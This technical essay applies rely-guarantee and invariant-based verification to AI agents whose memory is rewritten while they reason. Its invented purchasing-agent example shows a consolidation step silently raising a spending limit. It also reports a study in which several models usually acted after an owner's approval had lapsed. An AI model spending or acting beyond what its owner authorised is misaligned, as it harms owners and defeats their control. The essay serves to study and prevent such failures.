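# Verifying guarantees about agents that rewrite their knowledge while they reason

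## Agents whose reasoning changes their memory, and what a guarantee about them would say

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or paying an invoice, and surrounding software carries them out. Many current agents also reason from a memory that their own reasoning changes. They write notes about what a user prefers or what went wrong last time, read them in later sessions, and sometimes merge or delete them.

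Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program cannot misbehave in some stated way. From the 1970s on, researchers built proof methods for programs in which several activities share one memory. In rely-guarantee reasoning, the person writing the proof states which outside changes each activity can tolerate and which changes it may make. Separation logic confines a proof to the part of memory that an operation touches. How far these methods apply to agents that rewrite their own knowledge is an open question. As of December 2026, no published proof system appears to cover the whole problem, and most of the relevant theorems concern ordinary programs.

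An agent that forgets everything between tasks is much easier to reason about than one that retains memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the usual safety argument for a forgetful agent, which is that it behaves well if its current prompt is clean and its current tool calls are authorised. Retained memory breaks that argument because a record from months ago can supply the parameters of today's tool call. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety becomes a property of the transitions between the agent's states, and that checking single responses or actions will miss it.

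### The loop and the forms memory takes

The memory store is everything the agent can read back later: facts, notes, rules, plans and stored code. Each addressable item in the store is called a cell. On each pass through its loop, the agent reads some cells, deliberates, acts and writes something back. Deliberation covers all the steps between reading from the store and committing an action or a write. At intervals, a process called consolidation, often run by the agent itself, merges, summarises or deletes stored items.

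Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write this loop as a few equations. At step *t* the store is in state M. A retrieval operator R takes M, the agent's current observation and the task, and returns a memory signal m. The agent picks its action from the observation, the task and m. A formation operator F then turns tool outputs, reasoning traces and partial plans into candidate memories, and an evolution operator E fits them into the store, where it may combine redundant entries, resolve conflicts or discard information. The next state of the store is E(F(M, φ)), where φ is what the agent produced at this step. M therefore affects the agent's output, which in turn affects the next M. Not every system applies all three operators at every step. Some retrieve once, at the start of a task, and work from that copy until the end.

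Memory comes in several forms, and one agent may use most of them. The most short-lived is the context, the text the model is currently processing, which includes the conversation so far and recent tool results. Coding agents also keep note files. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and Claude writes its own notes in a separate directory. A retrieval index lets an agent search a body of documents too large for the context. Mem0 extracts single facts and preferences from conversations, and Graphiti stores relationships together with the times at which they held. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), also lists checkpoints from which an interrupted workflow can resume. Skill libraries hold procedures that the agent distilled from earlier successes and can run again, so a stored item may direct the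 next step as well as inform it. Hu and colleagues also count the contents of a model's weights as memory, but weights have no separate entry for a spending limit that a proof could refer to.

### One agent, several writers

Programmers know a version of this difficulty from multi-threaded programs, which run several sequences of instructions at once over the same memory, so that one thread can change a value while another is using it. The same can happen in what the user sees as a single assistant. In Letta's *Sleep-time agents*, an experimental feature of a platform for building agents, a background agent shares the primary agent's memory and modifies it asynchronously, by default after every five steps the primary agent takes.

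Owners also write to the same cells. A Claude Code user can open and edit Claude's note files during a session in which Claude also reads and writes them. When the index file nears its size limit, the software reminds Claude to merge or drop stale entries. So in the same minute, the agent can read a cell as it deliberates and condense it as it consolidates its memory, while the owner corrects it.

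Interference occurs when one activity changes memory while another is in progress. The harm depends partly on the kind of write. When several agents write at once, Letta's *Shared memory* rates appending as safe, targeted edits as mostly safe because they fail if the target text has changed, and full rewrites as unsafe because the last one replaces the others. Consolidation is often a full rewrite, so a pass that started from an old copy can erase a correction the owner made while it ran.

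Because language models take a long time to generate, an agent's memory has more time to change between a read and the write that depends on it. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, models an agent's operation as a read phase, a generation phase and a write phase, with generation lasting seconds to minutes. A database transaction normally protects what it has read with a lock or a snapshot for a bounded time, but the cells an agent has read are usually unprotected while the model generates. In Khan's constructed example, a booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting the reservation. Meanwhile the user moves the trip to 21 June, and the agent books the old date even though no component has failed. Khan studied systems of several agents, but the three phases apply equally well to one agent with a background process.

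Some designs avoid the overlap by pausing the agent while its memory changes. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes context compaction, the shortening of a conversation that has nearly filled the context, as a strict protocol. A second process watches the token count, pauses the agent, fetches its memory, has another model call summarise it, installs the summary and resumes the agent, waiting for an acknowledgement after each command. The agent has no record of the pause. When Waites asked a freshly compacted agent whether it had experienced compaction, it said no and explained the summary in its context as a briefing from the system.

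The consolidation job in Anthropic's *Dreams* runs for minutes to a few hours, reading an existing memory store and writing a new one. It never modifies the original, so the owner can review the result and discard it. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a store attaches to a session only when the session begins, so the new store cannot replace the old one partway through an agent's deliberation.

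Taking turns prevents overlap, but the memory still changes. If a summary is wrong, the next reader gets a wrong cell even when the hand-over was orderly. Waites gives the example of a person who mentions a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. After a few rounds of compaction, the summary may still mention sport but omit the gambling problem. The model would then lack the crucial fact when the person later asks for betting tips.

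### Safety properties, invariants and Hoare triples

The terms for stating a guarantee precisely come from *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977), which distinguishes safety properties (something will not happen) from liveness properties (something must happen). "The agent never pays more than its owner allows" is a safety property, and "the agent eventually places the order" is a liveness property. An agent that never buys anything satisfies the safety property, so a safety proof is no evidence that the agent is useful.

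The usual way to prove a safety property is to use an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. Lamport's example is a buffer with room for *b* messages, into which one process puts messages while another takes them out. If *n* is the number of messages in the buffer, the invariant is 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *b*. The proof checks that the invariant holds in the initial state and that any single step from a state where it holds leads to another where it holds. By induction it holds in every reachable state, so there is no need to list the enormous number of orders in which the two processes might take their steps.

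Proofs about single pieces of code use Hoare triples, named after Tony Hoare. The triple {P} C {Q} means that if P holds before command C runs, then Q holds after C finishes. *FM-Agent* (2026), which uses language models to help verify large systems, gives the example {x > 0} y := x + 1 {y > 1}. Triples can be chained, so if {y > 1} z := 2y {z > 2} also holds, then running the two commands in order takes any state with x > 0 to a state with z > 2. Proving each part separately and then deriving a property of the whole from those proofs is called compositional verification.

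The chain holds only if y > 1 is still true when the second command begins. In a program that runs alone, nothing can happen between the two commands. Lamport showed that when two processes share memory, an assertion can be true when one process reaches it and false by the time that process takes its next step, because the other process has changed the memory in between. Two proofs, each correct for its own process, therefore do not prove the pair correct. Lamport's remedy was to also check that no step of one process can falsify an assertion in the other's proof. Only the steps that can change the truth of the assertion need checking.

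Hoare's logic handles assignments well, even though they change memory, because the program text shows which variable each one sets. A prompt that asks a model to tidy its notes does not determine which cells the model will write or what it will put there. A proof that treats the notes as constant between two reads omits those writes, so it is correct only for a program whose notes do not change between the reads.

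### A purchasing agent

In an invented example of the failure, a purchasing agent buys supplies for its owner and keeps its spending limit in a cell called `limit`. Activity D, the deliberation, reads `limit`, plans an order and pays. Activity C, the consolidation, condenses the agent's notes and may rewrite `limit`.

The proof needs one more variable, `auth`, which stands for the owner's latest authorised limit and starts at 500. It is ghost state, meaning it exists only in the proof and does not affect execution. Neither D nor C can read it, and only a decision by the owner changes it. Lamport's buffer proof uses fictitious counters of messages sent and received for a similar purpose. The safety property is that every payment is at most `auth` when the agent makes it. The invariant is `limit` ≤ `auth`. Because the cell holds text, the comparison needs a convention, and the natural one is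 to treat the value of `limit` as the amount the text allows D to spend without asking.

With memory held fixed, D is easy to verify. Let *x* be D's copy of the limit and *p* the price of the order:

- {`limit` ≤ `auth`} *x* := `limit` {*x* ≤ `auth`}
- {*x* ≤ `auth`} choose an order with *p* ≤ *x* {*p* ≤ `auth`}
- {*p* ≤ `auth`} pay *p* {the payment was within `auth`}

Now suppose the cell reads "500, or 1,000 with approval", and the owner has not approved anything above 500. C runs first and shortens the note.

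| Step | Text in `limit` | D's copy *x* | `auth` | `limit` ≤ `auth`? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "500, or 1,000 with approval" | none | 500 | yes |
| C condenses the note | "1,000" | none | 500 | no |
| D reads `limit` | "1,000" | 1,000 | 500 | no |
| D pays 900 | "1,000" | 1,000 | 500 | no |

The payment is 400 over the limit, even though D did what its proof describes. All three triples are still true, but the precondition of the first was false when D started. C may even have met a sensible-looking contract of its own, such as one requiring every figure in the summary to appear in the original, since 1,000 did appear there. Each part is correct by its own specification, but together they overspend because C's contract guarantees less than D's proof assumes. This could have happened even if C and D had not overlapped.

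The run also shows why the property has to include `auth`. A guarantee that refers only to the agent's own memory can hold even when that memory is wrong. This run, for example, would satisfy the specification "every payment is at most `limit`", since 900 is less than 1,000.

Lamport's induction exposes the fault once C is included in the list of steps. The initial state satisfies the invariant, since 500 ≤ 500, and D preserves it because D writes neither variable. But C turns a state that satisfies the invariant into one that does not, so the proof fails. His formalism can also represent a language model's unpredictability, because it allows a step to have several possible results. The invariant must then hold after every text the model could write into the cell, and it plainly does not if the consolidation step's output is unrestricted. How often models really make such errors has to be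 measured, but a single possible bad output is enough to make the proof fail.

Ding and colleagues reach a similar requirement from system design. In their scheme, summarising or compressing records must not change which decisions those records may license, and authority may narrow over time but never silently broaden again. C breaks both rules. Ding and colleagues define the rules over typed records but do not prove that any particular agent obeys them. Their survey also suggests why one would want the guarantee before the payment rather than rely on repair afterwards. Only 27 of the 435 works expose any rollback mechanism, and a payment often cannot be literally undone. The model of Chen and colleagues has an obvious place for a check, since it separates proposing a memory update from selecting it and committing it.

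### Stating, proving and assuming

The term "verified agent" can blur the difference between stating a property and proving it. Stating a property requires vocabulary for it, which the variable `auth` supplies in the purchasing example. Published work on proving such properties is uneven. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives a basic Hoare-style treatment of agent actions that a proof checker has accepted without extra axioms, but its rely-guarantee treatment of parallel tool calls is only a specification.

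A proof covers a real system only if that system satisfies the proof's assumptions. Khan's machine-checked results assume that a model given the same inputs always produces the same output. Khan says the results depend on this assumption, and acknowledges that deployed models are random and that the guarantees weaken where the assumption fails. *PerMIT* (2026) has machine-checked theorems about the interface to an agent's persistent memory, and these also apply to a real system only if it satisfies their assumptions.

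Even the small proof about D assumes that D takes "500, or 1,000 with approval" to mean 500 when no approval has come, and that D never picks an order above the figure it has read. If only a sentence in a note file backs the second assumption, the proof has little support. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Claude treats its memory files as "context, not enforced configuration", and a user who wants to block an action whatever the model decides should install a hook, which is ordinary code that runs at a fixed point. For the purchasing agent, that would mean a payment tool that itself compares the price with the limit. The tool cannot read `auth`, which is not part of the running system, so it needs a real record of the owner's decision, stored where C cannot rewrite it.

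## Rely-guarantee reasoning: stating what other activity may change

A year before Lamport's paper, *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I* (Owicki and Gries, 1976) presented a proof system based on the same kind of check, which requires that no step of one process can falsify an assertion in the other's proof. For an assertion A and a statement T, the check is the triple {A ∧ pre(T)} T {A}, where pre(T) is T's precondition in its own proof.

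Their simplest example has two processes sharing a variable *x* that starts at 0. One adds 1 and the other adds 2, each in a single indivisible step. Alone, the first process satisfies {*x* = 0} *x* := *x* + 1 {*x* = 1}, but the other process can falsify either assertion. The proof therefore uses weaker assertions. For the first process, *x* is 0 or 2 before its step and 1 or 3 after it. For the second, *x* is 0 or 1 before its step and 2 or 3 after it. Four checks show that neither process can falsify the other's assertions. Both final assertions therefore hold when the two processes have finished, so *x* must be 3.

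Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, objected that Owicki and Gries's check comes too late. It needs the finished text of every process, so it can expose a wrong assumption after people have already built other work on it. Jones therefore put the permitted interference into each specification before anyone develops the processes. The objection is stronger for agents, because a consolidation step that calls a language model has no finished program text to check. The supplier may also replace the model or the prompt, and with Owicki and Gries's method someone would then have to check every assertion again.

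### The specification and the composition rule

A rely-guarantee specification is written R, G ⊢ {P} S {Q}. S is the program, and P and Q are its precondition and postcondition, as in a Hoare triple. The rely condition R and the guarantee condition G are relations between the states before and after a step. A plain name stands for a variable's value before the step and a primed name for its value after, so *t*′ ≤ *t* allows a step to lower *t* or leave it unchanged. According to Wickerson's lecture slides, *Rely-Guarantee*, the specification means that if the initial state satisfies P and every change by another thread is in R, then every final state satisfies Q and every change by S is in G.

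Jones also specified that omitting the rely condition means assuming that nothing else changes the shared variables. Ordinary Hoare triples make the same assumption implicitly.

Postconditions often must be weaker when other activities are running. Hayes, Meinicke and Meiring (2021), in *Deriving Laws for Developing Concurrent Programs in a Rely-Guarantee Style*, give the example of removing an item *i* from a set *w*. In a program that runs alone, the postcondition is *w*′ = *w* − {*i*}. If other threads may also remove items, that equation can be false at the end even though the operation removed *i*. Hayes and colleagues therefore keep only "*i* is not in *w*′" as the postcondition and move the rest into the guarantee, which requires that no step of the operation adds an item or removes any item except *i*.

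Proofs in this style depend on stability. An assertion P is stable under R if, for all states σ and σ′, P(σ) and R(σ, σ′) imply P(σ′). Any sequence of steps permitted by R therefore preserves P. To verify a basic command, one shows that it satisfies its Hoare triple, that its effect lies within G, and that its precondition and postcondition are both stable under R.

A more permissive rely condition makes stability harder to achieve. Wickerson, Dodds and Parkinson (2010), in *Explicit stabilisation for modular rely-guarantee reasoning*, give the example of a function that adds 1 to *x*. If no other thread changes *x*, a starting value of X leads to X + 1. If other threads may increase *x*, one can prove only that a starting value of at least X leads to a value of at least X + 1. Neither specification covers both uses, so the proof of the function may have to change when it moves to another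 program. A company that sells a memory component for agents would have the same problem, since it cannot know which background jobs its customers will run. Wickerson and colleagues leave the rely condition R as a parameter and weaken the postcondition only as much as the eventual R requires. The resulting specifications can become about as complicated as the code.

The parallel composition rule joins two such proofs:

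- Given R ∪ G₁, G₂ ⊢ {P₂} S₂ {Q₂}
- and R ∪ G₂, G₁ ⊢ {P₁} S₁ {Q₁},
- conclude R, G₁ ∪ G₂ ⊢ {P₁ ∧ P₂} S₁ ∥ S₂ {Q₁ ∧ Q₂}.

R covers interference from outside the pair. Each part must tolerate that interference and whatever its partner may do, so each part's rely includes the other's guarantee. We can then verify each part without looking at its partner's code.

*Distributive Laws for Parallel Composition in Rely-Guarantee Concurrency* (Hayes and Meinicke, 2026) illustrates the method with a parallel search for prime numbers. The threads share a set that starts with the integers from 2 to N. For each *i* from 2 up to the square root of N, one thread deletes the multiples 2*i*, 3*i* and so on. Every thread relies on the others never adding a number, and guarantees that it deletes only those multiples. When all the threads have finished, their postconditions imply that no composite number is left.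 The guarantees are needed to show that no thread deleted a prime.

### The purchasing agent with a fixed authorised limit

In the purchasing example, D deliberates and pays while C condenses the notes and may rewrite `limit`. The proof below is an invented illustration, and it holds `auth` fixed while the agent works. (An owner who edits the limit during deliberation would need a different rely condition.)

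| | D, the deliberation | C, the consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | `limit` ≤ `auth` | `limit` ≤ `auth` |
| Rely | `auth`′ = `auth` and `limit`′ ≤ `auth`′ | `auth`′ = `auth` and `limit`′ = `limit` |
| Guarantee | `auth`′ = `auth`, `limit`′ = `limit`, and any payment made in the step is at most `auth` | `auth`′ = `auth` and `limit`′ ≤ `auth`′ |
| Postcondition | *p* ≤ `auth` | `limit` ≤ `auth` |

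D's rely condition is the same as C's guarantee, and D's guarantee implies C's rely condition. The safety property is in D's guarantee rather than its postcondition because a postcondition describes only the final state, which an agent that runs in a loop may never reach. Jones requires rely and guarantee conditions to allow a step that changes nothing. C's guarantee allows such a step only in states where `limit` ≤ `auth` holds, but the proof involves only those states.

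We assume the software keeps D's copy of the limit, *x*, and the price of the order, *p*, private to D. If the copy sits in the model's context and a compaction process can rewrite that context halfway through a plan, then *x* is shared too, and the rely condition must protect it.

D's proof uses three assertions, and each has to be stable:

- `limit` ≤ `auth`, before D reads the cell, is stable because the rely condition gives `limit`′ ≤ `auth`′ directly.
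- *x* ≤ `auth`, after the read, is stable because nobody else changes *x* and `auth` stays the same. So *x*′ = *x* ≤ `auth` = `auth`′.
- *p* ≤ `auth`, after D has chosen an order, is stable for the same reason.

Someone proving D in isolation might also assert *x* = `limit` after the read. That assertion is true at first but unstable, because C may then lower `limit` from 500 to 300. The proof does not need it. If D pays 450 after the change, using its old copy, the payment exceeds the new `limit` but not the amount the owner authorised.

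C must keep `limit` at or below `auth` but cannot read `auth`. It can do this by never raising `limit`. If `limit` ≤ `auth` holds before the step and `limit`′ ≤ `limit`, then `limit`′ ≤ `auth`′ follows. Ordinary software can check this stronger guarantee by comparing the old and new text of one cell. The comparison stays valid while C works because D guarantees not to write to `limit`.

If nothing outside D and C changes `limit` or `auth`, and `limit` ≤ `auth` when D and C start, the composition rule shows that every payment D makes is within `auth`. This holds however their steps are ordered, including when C finishes before D begins.

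In the bad run, C condensed "500, or 1,000 with approval" to "1,000". The step left `auth` at 500, so `auth`′ = `auth` holds, but `limit`′ ≤ `auth`′ fails because 1,000 is greater than 500. C therefore cannot meet its obligation to show that its change lies within its guarantee. D's proof and the composition remain valid, so the engineer knows to repair C.

C did meet a weaker contract, about figures appearing in the original, which does not imply D's rely condition. If C's guarantee were relaxed to that contract, the two proofs would no longer compose.

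The guarantee also covers every intermediate state that D could observe. If C deletes the old note and then writes a new one, D might read an empty cell in between. If D treats an empty cell as "no limit", the deletion breaks the guarantee even if the new note is correct.

In Hayes and colleagues' formal definition, once another thread takes a step that violates the rely condition, the specification allows any behaviour from then on. After a consolidation that violates the condition, the proof therefore gives no assurance about any later payment in that run.

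### Aliases within one program

Rely-guarantee reasoning began with separate processes, but an agent may tidy its notes and plan its purchases in a single loop. The closest precedent for that case comes from sequential programs. Two references to the same object in memory are aliases, and a write through one can invalidate assumptions about the other. Gordon, Ernst and Grossman, in *Rely-Guarantee References for Refinement Types Over Aliased Mutable Data* (2013), treat aliases as if they were threads.

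In their system, a reference has the type ref{τ | P}[R, G], where τ is the type of the data and P is a property the program may assume about it. The rely R bounds what the program may do to the data through other aliases, and the guarantee G bounds what it may do through this one. P must be stable under R. Whenever the program duplicates a reference, the type checker requires each alias's guarantee to imply the other's rely.

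Their running example is a counter that never goes down, with the type ref{nat | any}[increasing, increasing]. Here "any" means the type places no condition on the current value, and "increasing" permits steps that raise the number or leave it unchanged. The program can copy this reference freely because its guarantee implies its own rely. Once the counter is above 0, the program can depend on that, whichever alias it uses next. Code that decrements the counter does not type-check.

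A reference of type ref{nat | any}[decreasing, increasing] permits raising the number but relies on its aliases only lowering it, so two identical copies would violate each other's assumptions. To duplicate it, the programmer has to split it into weaker references, such as two that each permit raising the number but rely on nothing about the other's changes.

Gordon and colleagues sketch the soundness proof and verify their examples with a prototype built in Coq, a proof assistant. Gordon, Ernst and colleagues (2017) later added case studies in Liquid Haskell, which automates much of the proof work.

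In the purchasing agent, D would hold a read-only reference to `limit` whose rely condition is that the figure never rises, and C would hold a reference through which it may only lower the figure. The two references could coexist even if one thread ran both activities in turn. Nobody appears to have built this for an agent's notes, and there are two obstacles. The type checker works on program code, whereas a model's edit arrives as text while the agent is running. Agents also copy facts, and no type on `limit` constrains the copies. For example, if an old plan contains "budget 1,000", that text is a separate cell rather than an alias of `limit`.

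### What a relation between two states leaves out

A guarantee has to cover the whole shared state. For the function that adds 1 to *x*, Wickerson and colleagues have to include a clause requiring every other variable to keep its value. This is easy with two variables, but an agent with ten thousand notes needs a guarantee that covers all of them, even if a consolidation pass touches only three. Separation logic and its combinations with rely-guarantee, such as RGSep, address this by limiting which memory a proof has to mention.

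A rely condition also omits the order in which changes happen, which thread makes them and how many there are. In his slides, Wickerson illustrates this limitation with two processes that each add 1 to a variable *x* that starts at 0. The result is 2, but the rely condition allows others to add 1 any number of times, so "*x* is 0 or 1" is not stable, and the plain method proves only that the result is at least 1. The earlier pair, which added 1 and 2, avoids this problem because the rely conditions distinguish the two kinds of step.

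Many rules for agents depend on counting. Suppose two deliberations run at once, each allowed to spend up to 500, and the owner wants the total to stay under 500. Each can rely on the other never making a single payment above 500, but this doesn't limit their total spending. The proof needs a running total in the state, and the software needs to keep that total and check and update it in a single step.

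Adding variables to the proof is the standard way to recover lost information, and Owicki and Gries used them to record history or to show which part of a program is running. But such variables can also make the proof of one part depend on the inner workings of another. Lamport's *Control Predicates Are Better than Dummy Variables for Representing Program Control* describes them as a way of encoding the other processes' "program counters", meaning their current positions in their code. Jones (2018), in *Exploring limits of Rely-Guarantee approach*, warns that in the extreme they can determine the environment's entire code. The variable `auth` is fairly harmless because it records a decision by the owner and nothing about how C works. A variable meaning "C has deleted the old note and not yet written the new one" would tie D's proof to one particular version of C.

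Lamport came to doubt the practice of splitting a proof into assertions attached to separate processes. He later wrote that it is better to state one global invariant, and that "Owicki and Gries and I just messed things up". The purchasing example partly supports him, since its proof relies mainly on the invariant `limit` ≤ `auth`. However, proving a global invariant requires examining every kind of step in the system, so a separate contract for the consolidation model is worth having when a supplier changes that model every few months.

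### A collector that runs under a working program

Garbage collection is the hardest well-studied case that resembles consolidation. A garbage collector finds memory that a program can no longer reach and frees it for reuse. If the two run at the same time, the program keeps rearranging the memory that the collector is inspecting. *Investigating the limits of rely/guarantee relations* (Jones and Yatapanage, 2019) uses an algorithm by Mordechai Ben-Ari to find where rely-guarantee reasoning stops working.

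The algorithm consists of the Mutator, which is the working program, and the Collector. The Collector goes through all the nodes in memory and, for each marked node, marks the nodes it points to. It repeats this pass until the number of marked nodes stops rising, then frees every unmarked node.

*The Complexity of Interference* (Yatapanage, 2026) describes how a node can get lost. Suppose node K points to node L, which is still unmarked. The Collector examines a third node, J, and finds no pointers. The Mutator then makes J point to L and deletes the pointer from K. When the Collector reaches K, it finds no pointers there either. The count has not risen, so the Collector frees L, although J now points to it.

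Ben-Ari's rule prevents this by making the Mutator mark L after redirecting J and before changing anything else. L is still unmarked between these two steps, but Jones argues that it is safe. Since the Mutator was able to reach L, another pointer to L must exist, and the Collector can find L through it. The Mutator can delete that pointer only after marking L.

A rely condition relates the state before a block of outside steps to the state after it, and cannot refer to a state in between. It therefore cannot express the sequence "redirect, then mark, then delete". Jones and Yatapanage conclude that the last step of the development is "just beyond" what rely-guarantee relations can express.

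The same hazard could arise in an agent. Suppose a consolidation pass deletes notes that no current plan cites. It checks a new plan and finds no citation of the owner's approval. D then adds the citation to the new plan and removes it from an old one. The pass checks the old plan, finds no citation there either, and deletes the approval, though the new plan now cites it. Garbage collection is easier than consolidation because "unreachable" has an exact definition and a correct collector never alters what the program can still reach. Consolidation rewrites notes that are in use, and whether a note is still needed is often a matter of judgement.

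Researchers have proposed several ways round the limit:

- **Make the two steps one.** If the Mutator redirected and marked in a single indivisible step, an ordinary rely condition would be enough, as Jones shows in a simplified version. The Mutator in the real algorithm cannot do this.
- **Add a ghost variable.** A variable called `tbm`, for "to be marked", holds the node that awaits marking, and the Collector relies on the Mutator dealing with it before anything else. The Collector's specification then contains details of how the Mutator works.
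- **Use temporal logic**, which can express the order of events over a whole run. Proofs then have to consider whole runs instead of single steps. Jones worries that such a logic is too expressive and leads back to arguing about the combined code.
- **Replace relations with processes.** In *Generalised rely-guarantee concurrency* (2016), a guarantee can itself be a small process, such as exactly one step of a given kind among steps that change nothing. This recovers order and number, but a specification can come to look like the program it constrains.

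In 2018 Jones preferred a narrower rely condition that applies only between the redirect and the mark, and he conceded that this limits compositionality too. In Yatapanage's newer proposal, the Collector's rely condition mentions a private set of nodes that the Collector is not due to revisit. The Mutator has no access to that set, so she proves a property of the Mutator for every possible set. Roughly, if the marked nodes in a set have no unmarked children before the Mutator acts, then afterwards either the Collector can still reach every unmarked child by a route it has not finished, or the number of marked nodes has risen and the Collector will make another pass. The property therefore holds for the Collector's private set. The variable `tbm` remains, but only in the Mutator's half of the proof. Yatapanage is still completing the machine-checked version.

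The proposal suggests a useful form of guarantee for agents, in which C never raises the figure in any cell that holds a limit. C then does not have to determine which cells D has read, which it usually cannot do. However, C must follow this rule even for cells nobody is using, much as Ben-Ari's Mutator marks more nodes than it needs to.

Rely-guarantee methods can still handle garbage collectors. Zakowski, Cachera and colleagues (2017) verified one with the Coq proof assistant in *Verifying a Concurrent Garbage Collector using a Rely-Guarantee Methodology*. In the algorithm they verified, the two components can see each other's current state, which Yatapanage counts as a loss of compositionality. Machine checking seems nearly essential for such proofs. The number of proof obligations for fine-grained collectors "becomes quickly overwhelming", according to *Operational methods in semantics*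 (2025), and Yatapanage notes that Ben-Ari's own correctness proof was flawed and that several other authors made similar mistakes.

### Who shows that the rewriting process keeps its guarantee

The collector proofs can show that the Mutator meets its guarantee because the Mutator follows a fixed algorithm, in which the marking step comes after every redirect. The corresponding guarantee for the purchasing agent is that C never raises `limit`. If C is a model call whose output goes straight into the cell, there is no such algorithm to examine, and a prompt instruction to preserve spending limits states the guarantee but doesn't prove that C meets it.

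Existing memory systems do not supply the missing guarantee. Khan observes that MemGPT, an early system that gave language models editable long-term memory, and its successor Letta provide no explicit consistency contract for concurrent memory edits. Someone verifying D against such a system could write down the rely condition that D needs, but would find no guarantee to match it. The composition rule would still be sound, but it could not be used to prove anything about the agent's payments until someone showed that every text C can write stays within the guarantee.

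## Decisions based on memory that changed during deliberation

The proof for the purchasing agent assumed that D reads `limit` in a single step and that the owner does not change `auth` while D works. In practice, an agent reads several cells at different moments, and an owner can change `auth` at any time. Either can cause a stale read, in which D bases a decision on a value after its cell has changed.

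### Interference within a single expression

Hayes, Jones and Meinicke (2024) point out in *Handling expression evaluation under interference* that even arithmetic is unsafe to treat as one step. In a program that runs alone, *v* := 2 × *v* and *v* := *v* + *v* have the same effect. If another thread can change *v*, only the first is certain to compute an even number, because the second reads *v* twice. If *v* changes from 3 to 4 between the reads, the sum is 7. For the same reason, *v* − *v* might not be 0.

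Tests have a similar weakness. A program may find that *v* ≤ *w* and choose the branch that depends on it, but another thread may make this false before the branch begins. Most earlier rely-guarantee systems treat evaluation as atomic, meaning that other threads cannot interfere partway through. Some justify this by letting each expression mention only one shared variable, and only once. Hayes and colleagues object that real machines fetch variables separately, and that a theory that assumes atomic evaluation cannot prove that restriction correct.

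Their own rules drop the atomicity assumption but require the precondition to be stable under the rely condition. For each value a variable might yield, the proof must also include a stable fact that follows from reading that value. Together, these facts must imply the conclusion the program needs.

Suppose a program tests *v* ≤ *w* while other threads never raise *v* or lower *w*. Once the program has read *k*₁ from *v* and *k*₂ from *w*, both *v* ≤ *k*₁ and *k*₂ ≤ *w* stay true. If *k*₁ ≤ *k*₂, then *v* ≤ *w* holds when the branch begins, even though the program read the two variables at different times.

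An agent that reads its notes one by one can make the same error. Suppose it keeps the city and month of a trip in separate cells, and the user changes the trip from Paris in June to Rome in July between the two reads. The agent may then plan for Paris in July, a trip that was never in the memory store. The rules of Hayes and colleagues are hard to apply to a whole deliberation, because nobody can write down how a model's plan depends on each note it read. They do apply to a simple comparison such as *p* ≤ `auth`, so the proof should rely on comparisons like that.

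### The owner lowers the limit

In a second invented run, the owner cuts the authorised limit from 500 to 200 while D is planning an order for 450, and the software copies the new figure into `limit` in the same step.

| Step | `auth` | `limit` | D's copy *x* | Price *p* | *x* ≤ `auth`? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D reads `limit` | 500 | 500 | 500 | none | yes |
| D chooses an order | 500 | 500 | 500 | 450 | yes |
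| The owner lowers the limit | 200 | 200 | 500 | 450 | no |
| D pays 450 | 200 | 200 | 500 | 450 | no |

To allow the owner's change, we must replace `auth`′ = `auth` in D's rely condition with `auth`′ ≤ `auth` and `limit`′ ≤ `auth`′. The assertion `limit` ≤ `auth` is still stable, but *x* ≤ `auth` and *p* ≤ `auth` are not, and the payment depends on the latter. Both fail the *v* ≤ *w* test because `auth`, which takes the place of *w*, can now decrease. They would remain stable if the owner only ever raised `auth`.

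The consolidation, C, can also act on a stale read and so violate the guarantee that it never raises `limit`. If C reads 500, the owner changes it to 200, and C then writes back its tidied text with the old 500, C has raised the limit. To prevent this, C has to compare the old and new text in the same step as its write.

One could instead weaken the safety property to require only that each payment is within the limit that was in force when D read it. This weaker property is provable. It might be enough for an owner buying stationery, but not for one who cut the limit because of suspected fraud.

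Such changes can occur during many ordinary tasks. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks in which one agent makes several tool calls. They judged that in 56 of them, a later call depends on information read by an earlier call staying the same. The count includes every task where a change could cause a failure, whether or not one occurred.

Telling the model to respect the owner's current wishes is a weak remedy. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gave five models tasks in which an approval could lapse while the agent prepared to act. The prompt stated the authorisation rule. When the models received no notice that the approval had lapsed, all five usually acted anyway, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the lapse. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer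 by Qwen and Gemma.

### Locking, pausing and rechecking

D could lock the owner's record of the limit before reading it and release the lock after paying. While D holds the lock, `auth`′ = `auth` is true again and the original proof works. But the lock delays only changes to the record. If the owner decides on a limit of 200 while the record is locked, D still pays 450, so the proof is correct only if `auth` means the recorded limit rather than the one the owner has in mind.

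*CoAgent* (2026) argues that language-model agents would hold locks for minutes instead of the milliseconds usual in databases, blocking other agents and making deadlocks routine. Agents also tend to read widely, for instance by searching a whole repository, so they would have to lock a lot of data.

A second repair forbids all changes to the memory store during deliberation. This suits consolidation, which can usually wait, but it would prevent the owner from editing any cell until a long task ended. A less restrictive version gives D a snapshot, a private copy taken at one moment, and lets others edit the original. D's reads are then consistent with one another, which rules out the plan for Paris in July, but D still pays 450 against a limit of 200 because the snapshot doesn't include later edits.

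The third repair checks the limit again in the same atomic step as the payment. Let *r* be the stored record of the owner's limit, which the software keeps equal to `auth`. The payment step becomes "if *p* ≤ *r*, pay *p*; otherwise refuse", and *r* cannot change between the check and the payment. Every payment is then within `auth` at the moment D makes it, whatever *x* was and however D arrived at *p*. The proof no longer needs any assertion about D's copy to be stable.

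Moving the check closer to the payment makes a collision less likely, but the safety proof holds only if there is no gap between them. Lilienthal and Hong fused pairs of tool calls into single tools, which cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in one test environment but did not eliminate it.

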